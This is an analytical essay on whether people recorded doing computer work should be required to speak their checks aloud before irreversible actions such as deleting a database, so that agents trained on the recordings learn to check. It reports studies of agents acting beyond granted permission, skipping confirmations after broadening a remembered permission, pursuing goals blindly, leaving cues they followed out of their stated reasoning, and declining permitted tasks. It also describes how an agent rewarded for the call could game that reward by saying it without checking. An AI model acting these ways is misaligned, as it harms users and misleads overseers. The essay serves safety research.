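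On average, the models set out to pursue the goal blindly in 80.8% of tasks and succeeded in 41.3%. Shayegani and colleagues had refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Adding one instruction to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate of blind attempts from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1, a large improvement that still left many failures.

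A model can also be influenced by something its reasoning never mentions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An investigator who reads an agent's stated checks may therefore miss the cue that the agent followed, as well as seeing dangers that it ignored.

### One waived confirmation

Agents can also lose the habit of checking after training. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. The agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. In a new session, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing where a company sends its payments.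 Asking the user or making a quick check would have revealed a problem.

Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. With the notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The agents also skipped checks that would not have disturbed the user, though nobody had asked them to skip those.

Liang and colleagues trace part of this to how the agents wrote the notes. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had given. In their small formal example of the error, a full memory pairs an action with the context in which it was right, while a shortened one keeps only the action. An agent that follows the full memory exactly never acts in the wrong context, but one that follows the shortened memory acts in every context, so its rate of harmful actions equals the share of situations in which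 the context differs from the original.

The recording that omits the server's name loses a condition in the same way. The engineer's rule was "delete if this is server two", but the recording includes only "delete". Restoring the condition may not be enough to prevent unsafe actions. When Liang and colleagues gave the agents the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, because the agents applied the permission more widely than the user's words justified.

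### Training by reward

Developers can also train an agent by letting it try tasks and rewarding good results. Unlike cloning, this method takes the consequences of an action into account. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for deleting the database on server two, earns 0 for doing nothing, and loses c points for deleting on server one. With the same mix of 95 occasions on server two and five on server one, an agent that always deletes without looking earns 0.95 − 0.05c on average. An agent that looks first, losing k points for the extra step, and deletes only on server two earns 0.95 − k. Looking first earns more whenever k is less than 0.05c.

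If a wrong deletion loses the agent 20 points, looking first is worth almost any effort, and the agent can learn this without seeing a careful engineer do it. If the reward covers only finished tasks, the penalty c is zero and looking is a waste of time. Rewards for brevity discourage looking further. *WM-R1* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, includes a reward that discourages redundant steps. Removing it lowered success by 3.3 points, while removing the agent's written reasoning lowered it by 5.2. Discouraging redundant steps makes sense for agents that wander, but it could also discourage checks, since each check is an extra step.

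In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, another 460 in which the agent noticed a hazard, such as a fake website, and finished the task safely, and 81 in which it refused because the request was harmful or could not be carried out safely. They then rewarded the model for completing ordinary tasks. The table shows how often it completed tasks on the OSWorld benchmark and how often it avoided harm on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which harmless-looking requests lead to harmful results.

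| Training | Tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then rewards for completed tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals, about 3% of the demonstrations, account for most of the improvement. They correspond to the five times the engineer closed the window, and the result suggests a few examples of stopping can matter more than thousands of completed tasks. Demonstrations of noticing a hazard and carrying on are more like a successful check than the refusals are, but they added little to harm avoidance. They may have taught the model about pop-ups and fake websites, which rarely appear in OS-BLIND. The measure also counts an agent that fails at a harmful task as having avoided harm, so some of the gain could come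 from incompetence or excessive refusal. However, the completion rate on ordinary tasks stayed steady, which suggests that neither explains much of the gain.

Rewarding completed tasks afterwards lowered harm avoidance by only two points. But Kang and colleagues trained with rewards for a limited time, and a longer run with no penalty for harm might lower it further.

Developers have also rewarded specific kinds of restraint. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, describes training in which a simulated user edited files while the model was working, and the model received a reward for leaving those edits alone. This addresses one cause of lost work without requiring the model to state any check.

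Rewarding the call itself would be riskier. If an agent earned points for writing "server two confirmed" before each deletion, the easiest strategy would be to write the words every time, whether or not it had checked. Rewarding the call only when it matches the connected server would make that strategy less effective, especially if the server varied often enough that a guess was usually wrong.

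## The case for requiring spoken checks when demonstrations are recorded

The proposal is that companies recording people at work to train computer-use agents should require them to make a call before certain actions. The argument for it has six premises:

1. Operators make checks that ordinary recordings miss.
2. A required call puts those checks into the recording.
3. The call usually reports a real check.
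4. Having to make the call does not spoil the work.
5. A model trained on the recordings learns to make the check and to act on what it finds.
6. No cheaper method works as well.

The premise about what a model learns is untested, and the one about cheaper methods is probably wrong for most work on computers. The other premises look reasonable if the company collects the recordings carefully.

### What recordings miss and calls add

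Ordinary recordings lose details that matter for a check. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which evaluates agents on old business software, used screen recordings of expert work to generate written instructions. It warns that changes of focus, brief messages and unstated assumptions about the field may be faint or missing in such recordings. When focus changes, a different window starts to receive what the operator types, and an engineer with two servers open needs to notice this.

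Better recordings would be only a partial remedy, because even perfect video of the screen can't show whether the engineer took in what was on it. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 55 hours of expert work recorded at 30 frames a second, so it keeps the pointer movements between clicks that collections of occasional screenshots lose. A pointer hovering over a server's name, for example, hints that the engineer checked it.

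Speech can narrow this gap. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings of 72 people who talked through their reasoning before making risky choices. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, using either past choices alone or past choices and speech. On average, the programs written using speech fitted new choices significantly better, and they did so for 43 of the 72 people. The participants had no target to verify, so the experiment supports only the general point that people's words can contain information that their actions leave out.

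A harder objection to answer is that people cannot call a check they no longer notice making. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions when teaching had this problem. People also forget to talk. In *PointAloud*, Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) built architectural software that records what users say and where their mouse is pointing, a sort of desktop pointing-and-calling. They tried it with 12 professionals. They write that users of earlier think-aloud tools often did not know what the software was capturing and had little encouragement to speak. They also write that the effort of speaking has to bring users some benefit.

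Requiring a call helps with forgetting, because software can hold a deletion until the operator makes the call. But it reveals only the checks that someone has already listed. To find the others, a company could have a few engineers think aloud freely and then interview them about each decision.

### Whether the calls are genuine

The pilots Berman watched seem to have looked before nearly all their answers, but they had passengers on board. Someone paid to record demonstrations on a server copy filled with invented data has much less reason to look. Calls made without looking could therefore be far more common in training data than in cockpits.

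Empty calls can do real damage. If one call in ten is empty, about one in ten of the recordings made on the wrong server will contain the words "server two" followed by a deletion, and a model that copies the recordings faithfully will delete about 10% of the time when it is on the wrong server.

Software can remove most of these cases by comparing each call with the server's true state and setting aside recordings where the two differ. The empty calls that remain happened to be true. They are less harmful, but they may still teach the model to speak without looking first. If engineers have to run a command to get the value they call, reviewers can also set aside recordings where the command is missing.

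Safer behaviour can be worth recording even if operators would not have shown it without a rule requiring spoken checks. An engineer who would have deleted without looking now looks, because the call must include a number. Another objection is that the rule itself creates this caution. That would spoil the data for a psychologist, but a developer wants an agent that deletes safely. A model would do better to learn from the Strasbourg surgeons' videos after the talk than from their more natural videos of the year before.

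This reply is limited because a model trained on required checks may learn to check before deletions but never learn to be wary of anything else. Engineers who check of their own accord often do so because something seems slightly off, and a model might learn from them when to be suspicious, whereas engineers under a rule check whenever it applies. Companies should also label the recordings as made under a rule, so that nobody later takes them as evidence of ordinary practice.

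### The cost to the work

Talking can interfere with the work, as it did for some of the drivers who gave a commentary. Frequent pointing-and-calling may also have tired the factory workers slightly.

However, an engineer can pause before deleting something. If an engineer takes two irreversible actions an hour and each call takes five seconds, the calls take up ten seconds an hour, or about 0.3% of the time. Talking continuously would take much more time. The objection is stronger for work that can't be paused, such as driving. A company recording drivers would probably do better to collect their comments afterwards.

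### Whether a model would learn to check

Nobody seems to have tested the proposal directly by training one model on recordings with required calls and another on recordings without them, then counting how often each takes a harmful action. Hu and Clune's maze experiment made a similar comparison, but a program generated the thoughts, and the main measure was how many mazes the models solved.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the closest practice to spoken checks in actual use. The team building this computer-use agent first tried adding reasoning to actions after they were recorded, but found it almost impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. They then asked people to think aloud while working, including experts doing complex tasks and novices figuring out unfamiliar ones. Software transcribed the speech and matched it to the actions on the screen, and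 language models turned the transcripts into coherent reasoning.

This rewriting could easily remove a muttered doubt or add a check that the person never made. The finished agent completed 47.5% of OSWorld benchmark tasks, but it had also learned from tutorials, synthetic data and rewards, so the score does not show how much the speech contributed. The people also spoke freely and were not required to make calls before risky actions.

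*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test, using a robot arm. The people teaching it put markers on the objects that mattered and said what they were doing or attending to. Training used these hints to filter irrelevant details out of the camera images. In one task, the robot had to scoop the contents of a pan if it held meat and stir them if it held vegetables. A sauce bottle always stood near the meat and a tomato can near the vegetables during training, but not in the test. Robots trained with the hints succeeded significantly more often than robots trained by two other methods.

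A simulated task in the same study is more like the two servers, because the right action depended on a single observed fact. The robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a sliding door if it was off. With the hints, it learned the task from 40 demonstrations and did significantly better than four other methods. But ordinary behavioural cloning, which had no hints, also did well. When the deciding fact is easy to see and the demonstrations include both outcomes, a model may learn the rule from the actions alone, and calls would add little. They would probably help most on cluttered screens or where a misleading cue, such as a window's position, usually matches the right answer.

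When users had the same amount of time to teach the robot by either approach, the robots that received hints performed better, which suggests that the extra effort can be worthwhile. However, the robots received hints only during training and never had to find a fact or report it. The study therefore shows that words can direct a model's attention, but not whether a model would learn to check.

Even a model that learns to make accurate calls may fail to act on them, as agents in the office tasks sometimes failed to act on conflicts they had written down. There is no good answer to this objection in existing studies. Recordings in which engineers make a call, find a problem and stop should give a model the best chance of learning to stop when a call reveals a problem, but only an experiment can show whether it learns this.

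### Cheaper ways to record a check

A read-only command, such as one that prints the name of the connected server, displays something without changing it. Logging these commands is one of several alternatives to a spoken call.

| Method | What it captures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required spoken call | What the engineer says the value is, just before acting | A few seconds per action, plus a microphone | Checks that are not on the list; whether the engineer looked |
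| Log of read-only commands | The command, the server's answer and the time | Almost nothing | Facts read straight from the screen; whether the engineer read the answer |
| Eye tracking | Where the engineer looked | Equipment, and setting it up for each person | What the engineer understood |
| Commentary on a replay | Checks and reasons that the engineer remembers | At least as long again as the recording | Forgotten checks; it may also include invented ones |
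| Reasoning written by a model | A plausible account of each action | A little computing | Anything absent from the recording |

For work on computers, logging read-only commands seems to give the most benefit for the effort. The log includes the server's response, whereas a call includes only what the engineer says. A model can also learn to run the commands itself, if later processing doesn't remove them from the recordings. The main weakness is that engineers often check by glancing at something already on the screen, which leaves no command to log. But a company could require a read-only command before each deletion, just as it could require a call, and so record the check without any speech.

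Speech can capture information that eye tracking misses. *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) recorded both while people guided a robot through tasks such as stacking and pouring. Some people looked at all the relevant objects at the start, while their speech also covered the order of the steps, the goal and how to avoid errors. Similarly, an eye-tracker might show that the engineer looked at the number of connected customers, but only the engineer could explain that any number above zero was a reason to stop.

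Commenting on a replay suits work that takes too much attention for the operator to talk while doing it. *EASELAN* (2025) describes recordings of people who thought aloud while setting a table and again afterwards. But an engineer watching a replay of a deletion already knows how it turned out, and may give an explanation that is plausible but inaccurate.

Transcribing speech has become much cheaper. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) used software to transcribe and annotate the speech of 640 people. People still checked the automatic transcripts of the table-setting recordings.

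When a model writes the reasoning, the operator has nothing extra to do. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) use this method, much as the OpenCUA team did, because the people being recorded do not explain every step. The model can name the server if the screenshot shows it, but the screenshot does not show that the engineer looked at a second monitor.

Model-written reasoning may also leave out doubt. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared such reasoning with what learners said while using tutoring software, and found the model's versions overly coherent, verbose and confident. Leaving out doubt is a serious fault in a dataset meant to teach caution, because hesitations and second thoughts are some of the best evidence of caution.

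The claim that no easier method works as well is therefore probably false for most computer work. Speech has a clearer advantage when no command can supply the fact, such as when a technician reads the label on a disk before pulling it. A more defensible proposal would require a check before irreversible actions, typed where a computer can supply the answer and spoken elsewhere.

### A protocol for the two servers

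Suppose a company records engineers clearing old databases from copies of the two servers, filled with invented data. The recording software has a list of commands that can destroy data, and it doesn't run any of them until the engineer has made a call. The list is based on the type of command because engineers often can't tell whether an action is reversible, as at GitLab. Other commands don't need a call, because engineers who had to make one every minute would soon stop paying attention.

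The call has to contain observed values, such as "server two, 4.2 gigabytes, no customers". The software does not accept "OK" or "confirmed". Engineers get the values by running read-only commands, which stay in the recording.

The software reads the same values directly from the connected server and compares them with the call. It stores these readings separately from the training data, because a model trained on them could come to depend on information it won't have when deployed. If the values differ, the software blocks the command and a reviewer looks at the recording. The cause may be a transcription error, a slip of the tongue or an empty call. If an engineer said "server two" while connected to server one and then tried to delete, the reviewer keeps the recording out of the training data so that the model doesn't copy the mistake.

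In some sessions the company secretly plants a fault, either by connecting the engineer to the wrong server or by moving simulated customers to server two. Without these faults, the data would contain very few failed checks. If engineers are on the wrong server once in 500 deletions, 10,000 recordings will include only about 20 such cases. Planting a fault in one session in ten raises the number to about 1,000.

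Each fault has to be visible on the screen or through a command the engineer runs. Otherwise the model could only learn to stop at random. Engineers should know in advance that the company will plant faults, though not when. This will probably make them more careful than usual, which doesn't harm the training data but means their results will overstate how alert they are in ordinary work.

Planted faults also help measure how reliable the calls are. If engineers catch all of 60 planted faults, they probably miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind, because if they missed 5%, they would have only about a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

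The company keeps recordings in which an engineer found a problem and stopped, and counts them as successes. If the dataset contained only checks that passed, the model would learn to say the words but not to stop when a check fails. These recordings should also show what the engineer does next, such as reporting the problem or connecting to the right server and starting again.

Errors that engineers notice and correct are worth keeping too. Wang and colleagues argue that mistakes in human demonstrations are useful if developers can identify them and use them to teach a model to correct its own. A fairly small number of aborted runs might be enough, since 81 refusals accounted for most of the improvement in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

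### Recording people at work

Companies already record people to train agents, and one large programme went badly. According to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*, Meta told staff in April 2026 about its Model Capability Initiative, which captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of US employees. RTÉ reports that several employees called it "dystopian".

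Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were helping to train their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time or ask for a permanent exemption, Hale (2026) reported in *'We have heard your concerns'*.

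Later that month Meta paused the whole programme because sensitive data, including private conversations, had been visible across the company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). Meta has since indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme came back, but it has not explained how it used the data it had collected.

Workplace data can also end up outside the company. Researchers logged 121 instances in which nine monitoring platforms sent workers' data to other firms, according to Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026).

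A microphone would add to these risks, because it can identify the speaker and pick up colleagues who never agreed to take part. But it needs to be on only while the software is holding a command, which would be about ten seconds an hour at the rate assumed earlier. Typed calls need no microphone. The screen recording is more intrusive. The UI-TARS-2 developers installed their tool on people's own computers, where it ran during normal use. Recording on a separate machine with invented data would be much safer, but less realistic.

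Planted faults also produce a record of who missed what. If managers can use that record against people, engineers will concentrate on doing what the software requires. The company should keep these results out of appraisals and let people withdraw their recordings. Employees may also find it hard to refuse an employer's request, so a signed form is weak evidence of free consent. Paid volunteers from outside the company can refuse more easily, though they may know less about its servers.

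### An experiment to test the proposal

Researchers could test the proposal by randomly assigning engineers to work silently, run required read-only commands or make required calls, with the same jobs and planted faults in each group. They would then train five versions of one model on the three sets of recordings.

| Version | Recordings used | Change before training |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent work | None |
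| Reasoning added | Silent work | A language model writes reasoning for each action |
| Typed checks | Work with required commands | None |
| Spoken checks | Work with required calls | None |
| Calls removed | Work with required calls | The researchers delete the calls |

Removing the calls from the recordings separates the effect of the words from the effect of the rule on the engineers. If the model trained with the calls makes fewer wrongful deletions than the model trained on the same recordings without them, the words themselves helped. If these two models do equally well, but better than the model trained on recordings of engineers who worked silently, the benefit came from engineers looking more carefully and stopping more often.

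Each model then receives two versions of the same deletion job that differ only in how many customers are connected. The model should delete the database if there are none and stop if there are 400. The researchers vary the position of the windows and the wording of the request independently, so that the model can't infer the right action from either. Some jobs should also involve a danger that never appeared in training, such as a backup still in progress, to test whether the model has learned to look for problems in general.

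The researchers should count wrongful deletions and needless stops separately, since a model that never deletes anything would have a perfect record on the first measure. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) created matched versions of the same tasks, varying whether a task looked risky and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 were both 99.5% safe on forbidden tasks that looked routine, so a test of safety alone would have rated them equal. On permitted tasks that looked risky, Kimi K3 completed 58.7% and GPT-5.5 only 28.7%.

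Some of those unfinished tasks may have been ordinary failures, so completion rates measure excessive caution only roughly. In the server experiment, reviewers would count a stop as needless only if the model declined to delete, or stopped to ask, when the information it had showed that the deletion was safe.

The researchers can also test whether the calls affect the model's actions. In some runs where no customers are connected, they replace the model's call of "no customers" with "400 customers" just before it acts. If the model deletes anyway without rechecking the number, the call did not affect its action.

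Suppose the silent model wrongly deletes in 10% of the jobs where it should stop, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 5%. With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of trials needed for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 431

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. Each model therefore needs about 430 trials in which it should stop. Another 430 trials in which it should delete would be enough to detect a rise in needless stops from 5% to 10%. Five models would need 4,300 runs in total, which software can carry out unattended. If the researchers compare the spoken-checks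 model with each of the other four and tighten the test to allow for the four comparisons, they need about 610 trials of each kind per model.

These figures assume independent trials, but runs of the same job are not independent, because a model that fails a job once is likely to fail it again. If the correlation between runs of the same job is 0.2, running each job ten times multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each model would then need about 1,210 runs, ten on each of 121 jobs, instead of single runs of 430 different jobs. Two models trained on identical data can also behave differently by chance, so the researchers should train each version several times.

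The comparison between typed and spoken checks may need the largest test. If each model made a wrong deletion in 5% of 430 trials, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points, so the experiment could miss a noticeable difference in safety between the two methods.
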